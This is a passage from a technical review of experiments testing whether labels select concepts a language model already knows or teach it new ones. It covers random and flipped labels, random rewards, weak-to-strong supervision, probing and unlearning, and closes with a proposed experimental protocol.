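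The idea became well known through Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They put 16 labeled examples in the prompt and tested six language models, each with two prompting methods, on up to 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text generally lowered them more, by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly helped by showing what the task looked like.

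*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels that were wrong. On one hate-speech dataset, the difference between all-correct and all-wrong labels was about 80 points. The tasks where labels seemed not to matter were often ones on which the model hardly beat guessing even with correct labels. The paper measures the labels' share as

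(gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The share grew with the number of examples and shrank when the prompt described the task in more detail, as one would expect if instructions and labels can do the same job.

Shrivastava and colleagues report enough to estimate this ratio for more recent models. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 51% zero-shot, at most 61% with random labels, and about 68% with gold labels. The labels' share of the gain is therefore 7/17, or about 0.4. On Alpaca, the share is close to zero, because a single example with a random label brought Llama 3.1 70B within a point of its accuracy with gold labels.

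Accuracy can miss part of the effect of random labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct answer. When correct labels worked at all, random ones almost always did worse. For Llama 2 70B, random labels raised the average codelength by about 0.7 bits on film reviews and 1.2 bits on news topics. The gap grew with more examples and tended to be larger for larger models. This helps explain why Min and colleagues, who used 16 examples and mostly small models, found so little effect.

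Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and had models identify who wrote each one. Llama 2 models did significantly better than guessing, and they could have learned which style belonged to which author only from the labels.

However, random labels give the student contradictory examples, which should make it less certain, and Kossen and colleagues observed this effect. Part of the gap between gold and random labels therefore comes from harm done by the random ones, so the ratio can overstate how much correct labels contribute.

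Random labels also show the model which answers are possible and how common each one is. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested how much this matters by asking six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. With eight examples and balanced labels, the models got 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", they got at most 12% right. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the four models tested mostly answered with those words and gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Random labels work as well as they do partly because someone has already picked sensible answer words and balanced them.

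In a finer version of the control, Mahbub and colleagues randomised only some of ICM's labels, keeping their overall accuracy the same. Accuracy on the two sets of survey questions fell by about eight points, and for the national surveys it was no better than zero-shot. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports the same pattern on its own benchmarks. This is probably because the student would have made ICM's errors anyway, so copying them does little harm. Random errors are usually the easiest kind for a student to ignore, but a few dozen examples in a prompt may be too few for them to average out.

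Nearly all of these tests put the examples in a prompt, so they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, where Mallen and Belrose found that label quality matters much more.

### Flipped labels

Random labels remove information, while flipped labels reverse it, so every positive review is labeled "negative" and vice versa. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that random labels test whether the model still gives the original answer, while flipped labels test whether it learns the new relationship.

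In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues found that only large models followed flipped labels. They put 16 flipped examples per class in the prompt and scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy well below 50% meant that a model was following the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models barely changed, and the largest GPT-3 model dropped only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM also trained to follow instructions never went clearly below chance.

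Results for small recent models are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 79.3% with correct labels and 52.8% with flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn a reversed rule, citing a measure that stayed at zero. That measure would be zero for any model, because it only counts answers that match both the correct label and its flipped version. The accuracies suggest a partial effect, since about half of Llama's answers on film reviews followed the flipped examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that even some models of 1 to 2 billion parameters learned flipped tasks from the prompt.

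The number of examples and the training method also matter. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped sentiment labels but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone did badly with flipped labels and that fine-tuning did much better.

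A flipped task keeps the original concept and only swaps the names of the two classes, which is one bit of new information. A model that fails the test may still have learned a lot from labels in general but kept the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative". The test shows how far labels can move a student against its prior, but not how much correct labels add when they agree with it. Following labels against the prior has a drawback when the labels are weak, because a student that readily follows flipped labels may also readily copy its supervisor's errors.

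### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning has a version of the random-label test in which answers are rewarded at random rather than for being correct.

In 2025, researchers found that some Qwen models improved on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* cites work that found no such improvement in Llama models and attributes the Qwen gains to leaked data, because the models had seen the benchmark problems in pretraining. A random reward favours no answer on average, so the gain must come from some other part of training. For example, the model may learn the answer format or become more likely to give the answer it already gave most often. Either change could bring out answers it has memorised.

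A Qwen model's improvement from correct rewards isn't a fair measure of what it learned from them, because part of the improvement might have come from any training at all. The random-reward run shows roughly how large that part is, but it can't separate memorised answers from real ability, since random rewards could bring out either. Separating them requires testing the model on problems it can't have seen.

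Leaked problems may also help explain why, in experiments by Rahman and colleagues, a Qwen model gained much more than a Llama model from training on eight problems. They could affect label-free baselines too. The ICM researchers argue against this because their Llama models scored close to chance zero-shot. That is weak evidence, since a flawed prompt can hide memorised answers as easily as ability. Their better evidence is that ICM also worked on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data that was not in its pretraining.

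## How can an experiment tell selecting a concept from teaching it?

If a student beats its no-label baseline by ten points, the labels helped, but the gain alone doesn't show whether they selected a concept or taught one. In theory, selecting and teaching are the same process. An ideal Bayesian learner treats every label as evidence, raising the probability of the concepts that fit it and lowering the rest, whether the right concept started with a probability of 1 in 4 or 1 in 2^1,000.

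Selecting a concept takes less evidence than teaching one, so the two differ in degree. A concept with a prior of 1/4 takes 2 bits to pick out. A concept with a prior of one in 2^1,000 takes 1,000 bits, which requires at least 1,000 yes-or-no labels because each carries at most one bit on average. An experiment can measure how many bits or labels the student needs, and test whether labels can teach it a rule that its prior gives very little probability.

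Many tasks will involve both selecting a concept and teaching it. A student may need only a few labels to identify the task as spotting rude comments, then hundreds more to learn which comments a particular website counts as rude.

### Is there a sharp line?

Li and Liu looked for a sharp line by borrowing the idea of free energy from physics. In their account, fine-tuning gives every possible answer an energy, and the model shifts towards answers with low energy while staying close to its pretrained probabilities. For a model that learns from demonstrations, the energy of answer y to input x is

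E(x, y) = −β log( p_demo(y|x) / p_0(y|x) )

Here p_demo is how often the demonstrations give that answer, p_0 is the probability the pretrained model gives it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. If the demonstrations give an answer more often than the pretrained model does, its energy is negative and training makes it more likely. If the pretrained model gives the answer a probability of zero, the energy is infinite, and no reweighting of the model's existing answers can produce it. Li and Liu see this as the boundary between elicitation and creation.

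Since a language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, they add four practical categories of behaviour. The model may already produce a behaviour reliably, or rarely but often enough to appear in a large sample. The behaviour may instead depend on a long chain of unlikely steps, which ordinary sampling won't complete without search or tools, or it may be out of reach until the model gets new information. Making reliable or rare behaviours more frequent counts as elicitation.

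A researcher can find rare behaviours by sampling the pretrained model many times before training it further. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 samples and a 99% chance of appearing in 5,000. Whether a behaviour counts as selected or taught therefore depends on how many samples the researcher draws, and Li and Liu acknowledge that their notion has no unique estimator.

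For yes-or-no labels, the researcher would have to sample sets of answers, because random guessing gets any single answer right half the time. A model that guesses will label all 20 questions in a set correctly about once in a million attempts, so a model that does so once in a thousand probably has the concept in some form.

### Six tests

Without a sharp line, researchers have to combine several imperfect tests.

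| Test | Expected if labels select | Expected if labels teach | A result that would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more labels | Performance levels off early | It keeps rising as labels cover more of the task | A new but simple rule also levels off early |
| Make some labels wrong at random | Little change | Performance falls | With thousands of labels, random errors average out even for a new rule |
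| Add labels that separate two salient concepts | A few labels switch the student from one to the other | The student changes slowly | The student doesn't switch, because its version of the right concept fits the labels badly |
| Use an arbitrary concept | Labels add little | The student learns it | The "new" concept is an old one with new class names |
| Score the student where its supervisor is wrong | It is often right | It repeats the errors | The errors follow a concept the student already had, so copying them is also selection |
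| Remove the relevant knowledge first | Labels lose most of their effect | Labels still help | The knowledge was only hidden, and fine-tuning brings it back |

An early plateau is easy to look for but is weak evidence of selection. Simple rules, such as how to win at tic-tac-toe against a predictable opponent, can cause a misleading plateau, and so can rare rules. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs saves only about πΔ bits per input on average. If labels teach the student a rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of inputs, the average changes by only 0.02 bits, so the curve looks flat even though the student is still learning something new.

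Robustness to label errors also doesn't show by itself that a model is selecting a concept it already knows. Guan and colleagues' handwritten-digit network had no pretrained knowledge of digits, yet it classified about 92% of images correctly after training on data in which 80% of the labels were wrong. Testing for robustness is more informative with a few dozen labels, because random errors are less likely to average out.

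Each of these results applies only to the student that produced it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi note that one model can have latent knowledge of a fact while another has none, so the same label may select a concept in one student and teach it to another.

### Questions the supervisor gets wrong

If weak labels only select a concept the student already knows, the student should often be right where its supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues measured how often students repeated their supervisors' errors. Larger students repeated fewer of them, even though larger models should fit any pattern more easily. With the confidence term, a few students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor labels they were trained on.

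This supports selection, but the students still copied some errors. On the language tasks, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, stopping training at the best gold-label score instead of the best weak-label score raised PGR by about 15 points. With the confidence term, the difference was about 5 points.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looked for both selection and teaching in the same students. It used 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong experiments, four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and three students with 7 to 9 billion. The supervisors averaged 79.2%. The students averaged 75.1% before training, 82.5% after training on weak labels, and 86.3% after training on gold labels.

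The researchers then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the gold-trained student got them right. On questions that only the gold-trained student got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. The researchers attribute this to elicitation, because the supervisor got those questions wrong. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

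The 42.2% is important evidence that weak labels do more than select a concept the model already has, but it probably overstates how much they teach. On yes-or-no questions, the weakly trained student also gave the supervisor's answer in 28.1% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the gold-trained student was right, so some of its agreement with the supervisor doesn't reflect useful knowledge. Chance also contributes, because two students trained on the same gold labels in a different order will disagree on some borderline questions. Scoring a second gold-trained student on the questions the first one missed would show how much chance contributes. If the second student got 30% of them right, only about 12 points of the 42.2% could be credited to the supervisor.

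The same paper found that students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between this similarity in mistakes and the gain was −0.85, and −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This is consistent with supervisors passing on knowledge that students lack. But a clumsy prompt could also contribute to the correlation, by making the untrained student's mistakes look unusual and leaving it more room to improve.

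### New concepts and new names

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognizing a task from learning a new relation between inputs and labels. It measured recognition by putting randomly labeled examples in the prompt, and learning by replacing the original labels with numbers or letters that had no prior connection to the inputs. Learning improved with larger models and more examples, but recognition didn't. With the largest model and more than 16 examples, these symbols worked better than random ordinary labels.

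However, to sort film reviews into "3" and "7", a student only has to pick out sentiment, a concept it already has. The paper calls this learning, but it is selection in the sense used here. Flipped labels have the same limitation, since a flip adds only one bit to a familiar concept. A proper test needs a rule that sorts the inputs by a concept the student probably doesn't already have.

Looking inside the model may eventually help distinguish selecting a concept from teaching it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate sets of attention heads (the components that move information between words) for recognising a task and for learning its labels. It checks that the two sets work independently by disabling each set while the prompt contains flipped labels. So far this applies to examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning may work differently.

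### Removing what the student knows

If a student loses the relevant knowledge and labels still help it as much as before, the labels must be teaching it something. However, it is hard to be sure that the knowledge is gone. Unlearning methods train a model to forget chosen material, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that such models tend to recover the forgotten content when they are fine-tuned on harmless data. A researcher who used an unlearned student could therefore mistake recovered knowledge for something the labels taught. A model retrained without that content should not recover it this way.

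*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tests for hidden knowledge by retraining a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and checking whether the others come back. If the facts are independent, retraining on some can't teach the others, so any that come back must still have been in the model. Knowledge that came from fine-tuning was easier to remove. When the model was fine-tuned on made-up birthdays and then made to unlearn them, retraining recovered less than 35% of the information with two unlearning methods, but much more with a third. It is therefore safer to use a student that never had the knowledge than one that has unlearned it.

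### When the wrong concept is more salient

In most benchmarks, the right concept is also the most natural one for the student, so selection looks easy. Canavan and colleagues built datasets with a competing concept unrelated to the right answer. Their student was Llama 3.1 8B.

Three of the datasets came from GSM8K. Each prompt showed a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, and the model had to pick the better one. The researchers marked one of the two solutions at random. In one version, they added a statement to the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as the marked solution. In another, the marked solution had extra exclamation points and other punctuation. In the third, it was in the past or future tense.

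The LIAR dataset has public statements labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, with no correlation between the two. The prompt was about one or the other. The last dataset, Civil Comments, has comments from news sites that may be toxic, sexually explicit or uncivil in some other way. The prompt again specified which feature to look for.

The researchers compared three groups of methods. The prompting methods used no examples, randomly labeled examples or bootstrapped examples. The probing methods included contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a direction in the model's activations along which a claim and its denial get confident, opposite scores. Another, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction in which such pairs vary most, and an easy-to-hard probe learned from labeled comparisons of numbers. The third group combined prompting and probing. For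 reference, the researchers also ran prompts and probes with gold labels.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation, and within 2 points with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

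The problem is clearer on the other datasets. When the prompt asked for the political leaning of a LIAR statement, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When it asked for factual correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes. On Civil Comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the answers from every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

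Most methods therefore followed the most salient concept, even though the prompt named the right one. This differs from the poem task, where ICM failed with a prompt that never mentioned the sun.

Selecting a concept doesn't teach the student where that concept stops applying, such as on questions that have no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions and used Llama 3.1 70B to score how true each claim was. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and spread the math scores towards the extremes. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences among the math solutions, which is 50% when both kinds of claim have the same distribution of scores. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, although some were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones.

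### What a few labels could settle

Labels can rule out a salient but wrong concept if they include cases where it disagrees with the correct one. On the math problems, these are cases where the professor endorsed the wrong solution. A student that judges solutions well should need only a few of them.

The LIAR statements would probably take more labels, because a small student model can't reliably judge which political claims are true. Suppose its judgement of truth agrees with 65% of the gold labels, and political leaning, being unrelated to truth, agrees with 50%. The two give different answers on half of the statements, and on those the gold label matches the student's judgement of truth 65% of the time. Each label then shifts the odds towards truth by 0.13 bits on average. If the odds start at 10 bits in favour of political leaning, they become even after about 75 labels. A student whose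 judgement was 95% accurate would need about 5.

A slow switch can therefore mean that the student has a poor version of the right concept rather than none at all. A researcher can halve the number of labels by using only statements on which the two concepts disagree.

Weak labels might not help at all. If annotators tend to believe statements from their own party, their labels also favour political leaning, and more labels would make the problem worse.

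Labels from an easier task avoid such biases, and Canavan and colleagues hoped to combine the strengths of these labels with those of label-free methods. They trained one probe to minimise both the CCS loss on the unlabeled target data and the errors on labeled number comparisons. They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes. In some ensembles they weighted the probes by how well each did on the easier task, and in others by agreement among the probes.

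These methods sometimes did better than the rest, but none was reliable across the datasets. For example, on the mix of math and opinions, an ensemble of PCA probes weighted by the easy task ranked the math solutions poorly, perhaps because comparisons of numbers have no political leaning and so can't rule out political leaning as the concept. Labels for a few disputed statements would address the problem more directly.

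### Probes before and after training

A probe can also show how well a student represents the right concept before and after training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues fitted linear probes to the student's final activations on a subset of their language tasks. They trained the two probes in the table on gold labels.

| What they trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gold-label probe on the original student | 72% |
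| Gold-label probe on the student after fine-tuning on weak labels | 78% |
| Whole student fine-tuned on gold labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between probing the original student and fine-tuning it on gold labels. The probe was noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, so the student represented the right concept better than its answers showed.

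Burns and colleagues conclude that weak labels made the concept more salient. This seems plausible, but a student that learned something new from the labels would also represent the concept better afterwards. A useful control would fit the same probe after fine-tuning on random labels, or on weak labels for another task. If the probe also reached 78% then, the improvement would have little to do with the content of the weak labels. The original student may also have represented the concept better in its middle layers, which this experiment didn't probe.

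Another of their experiments raised salience without labels. Before training a student to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, they trained it on the text of the conversations without the ratings. This increased PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. The text may have taught the student something about conversations, but it contained no ratings.

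### Does ordinary training already elicit everything?

If the student already has the right concept, methods that rely more on its own judgement should reduce the damage from wrong labels. EleutherAI tried several such methods on the 21 datasets where there was room to improve.

In one experiment, EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice. Other experiments changed the training loss, for example by penalising uncertain predictions or by training only on examples where the student was unsure. In a third group, EleutherAI used the weak labels to fit simple classifiers to the original student's activations. It used these classifiers to make predictions directly, to relabel the data, or to drop the 10% of examples where classifier and label disagreed most.

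None of these methods consistently improved results, and the classifier-based ones generally did worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks.

The results don't strongly support that reading. All these methods reuse the same weak labels and the same student, so they add no new evidence about which answers are correct. If the student has learned some of its supervisor's errors, relabelling can pass them on to the next copy. EleutherAI also notes that repeated relabelling might lead the student to whatever concept is most salient to it, whether or not that concept fits the task.

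Other experiments suggest there was more to elicit. Mallen and Belrose used the same two models on three of their tasks, and accuracy rose from 77% to 87% as they spent more on gold labels. Teaching could explain some of that rise. But they had also found that labels for a few questions improved answers to unrelated ones, which the models could not have learned from those labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues got large gains by filtering weak labels, although they had trained their filter on gold labels. EleutherAI's experiments do show that a student's own judgement is hard to exploit without outside evidence. The team warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

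### A theory of partial knowledge

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a student that has part of the concept before training. Each input is a list of d numbers. The correct score is a sum of several components, one per task, and each component depends only on how far the input lies along one direction. Pretraining has narrowed down the direction for the current task to a space with s dimensions, where s is much smaller than d.

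They prove that a two-layer network can find the direction from about s^(3/2) weakly labeled inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this number doesn't depend on d. In their simulation, d was 1,024 and s was 128, so s^(3/2) was about 1,450. After 10,000 training steps, suitable neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for a second task kept their own direction almost exactly.

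This student is somewhere between selection and teaching. Specifying a direction to that precision takes roughly 1,700 bits in 1,024 dimensions and 210 in 128. Pretraining supplied most of the bits, but the labels still had to supply a substantial number.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The supervisor's error must be small, at most on the order of 1/√s, and nearly all inputs must come from the right 128-dimensional space. The inputs must also follow a Gaussian distribution, and the score must be the same for an input and its mirror image. The analysis covers only the network's first layer, so it shows that the student finds the right direction but not that the student's scores are accurate.

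It also doesn't explain why students beat their supervisors at the task itself. The supervisor's error limits the student's guaranteed alignment, and when Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its supervisor, they mean that the student keeps its other skills.

They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy related skills and needs far more examples than the weak-label method. But ordinary fine-tuning is given inputs from the full 1,024-dimensional space and unmodified labels, while the weak-label method uses inputs from the student's own narrower distribution and transforms the supervisor's scores before training. The advantage therefore seems to come from the inputs and the transformation, which would presumably help training on gold labels too.

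### A worked protocol

With password-locked models, we know that the student has the relevant knowledge, but we have no matching student that lacks it. An experiment with invented facts could provide both students.

1. Invent 1,024 minerals and toss a coin to decide whether each is safe or dangerous to handle. Independently make 40% of them blue, half of them hard, and half of them northern.
2. Make two copies of a pretrained model. Train the informed copy on short articles about every mineral, including what happened to people who handled it. Train the uninformed copy on the same articles with those passages replaced by neutral text.
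3. Ask both copies directly whether each mineral is safe. The uninformed copy should score about 50%. Suppose the informed copy scores 90%.
4. Fine-tune both copies to sort minerals into group A (safe) and group B (dangerous), without explaining the groups. Use 8, 32, 128 and 512 labels, with each set containing the smaller ones and the same number of training updates for every set.
5. Repeat this with gold labels, labels with 20% random errors, labels from a supervisor that calls every blue mineral dangerous, and random labels. The supervisor is also wrong 20% of the time, because half of the blue minerals are safe.
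6. Test every model on the 512 minerals that never received labels, and on the labeled ones with a reworded question.

With six random seeds, this takes 192 training runs. Half of the seeds should swap the group names, in case the model associates "A" with safety.

A coin flip decided which minerals are safe, so a label for one mineral gives no information about any other. Labels can therefore help on unlabeled minerals only by selecting a concept the student has already learned, while on labeled minerals they can also teach. The table shows the extreme outcomes after training on 512 labels, with random errors in about 102 of them.

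| Student and outcome | Unlabeled minerals | Minerals with a correct label | Minerals with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, labels only select | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Informed, labels select and replace facts | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Uninformed, labels teach single facts | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Uninformed, student learns nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real results will probably fall between these. The evidence for selection would be strongest if the informed copy came close to 90% on unlabeled minerals after 8 to 32 labels, even with random errors in those labels, and kept its own answers where the labels were wrong. If it adopted the wrong labels, the labels would be teaching it false facts as well as selecting a concept.

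The experiment tests which concept the labels select by using the supervisor that tends to call blue minerals dangerous. An informed student's accuracy on unlabeled minerals stays at 90% if it settles on safety, but falls to 74% if it learns to call every blue mineral dangerous.

The uninformed copy is a check for leaks. With 512 test minerals, it will rarely score above 55% by chance in any one run, so a higher average would mean that the articles or the names reveal the answer. With random labels, the informed copy should average about 50% on unlabeled minerals once the group names are swapped. If it does better, part of its improvement with weak labels came from the training process itself.

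None of this tests whether labels can teach a general rule. To test that, the researcher can redefine group A as hard minerals from the north and soft ones from the south. Both copies have read about hardness and origin, but neither property alone predicts the group. Testing this task with gold labels and with labels containing random errors adds 96 runs. If accuracy on unlabeled minerals stays near 50% with 32 labels but rises by the time there are 512, the labels have taught the student a combination it didn't readily use. If accuracy rises as quickly as it did for safety, the researcher can't use speed to tell selection from teaching for this student.

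The informed copy gets its knowledge from a short period of extra training, a weakness of the protocol that is hard to avoid. The birthday experiment suggests that such knowledge can be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining, so a student that loses invented facts when the labels contradict them might still retain facts it saw thousands of times.
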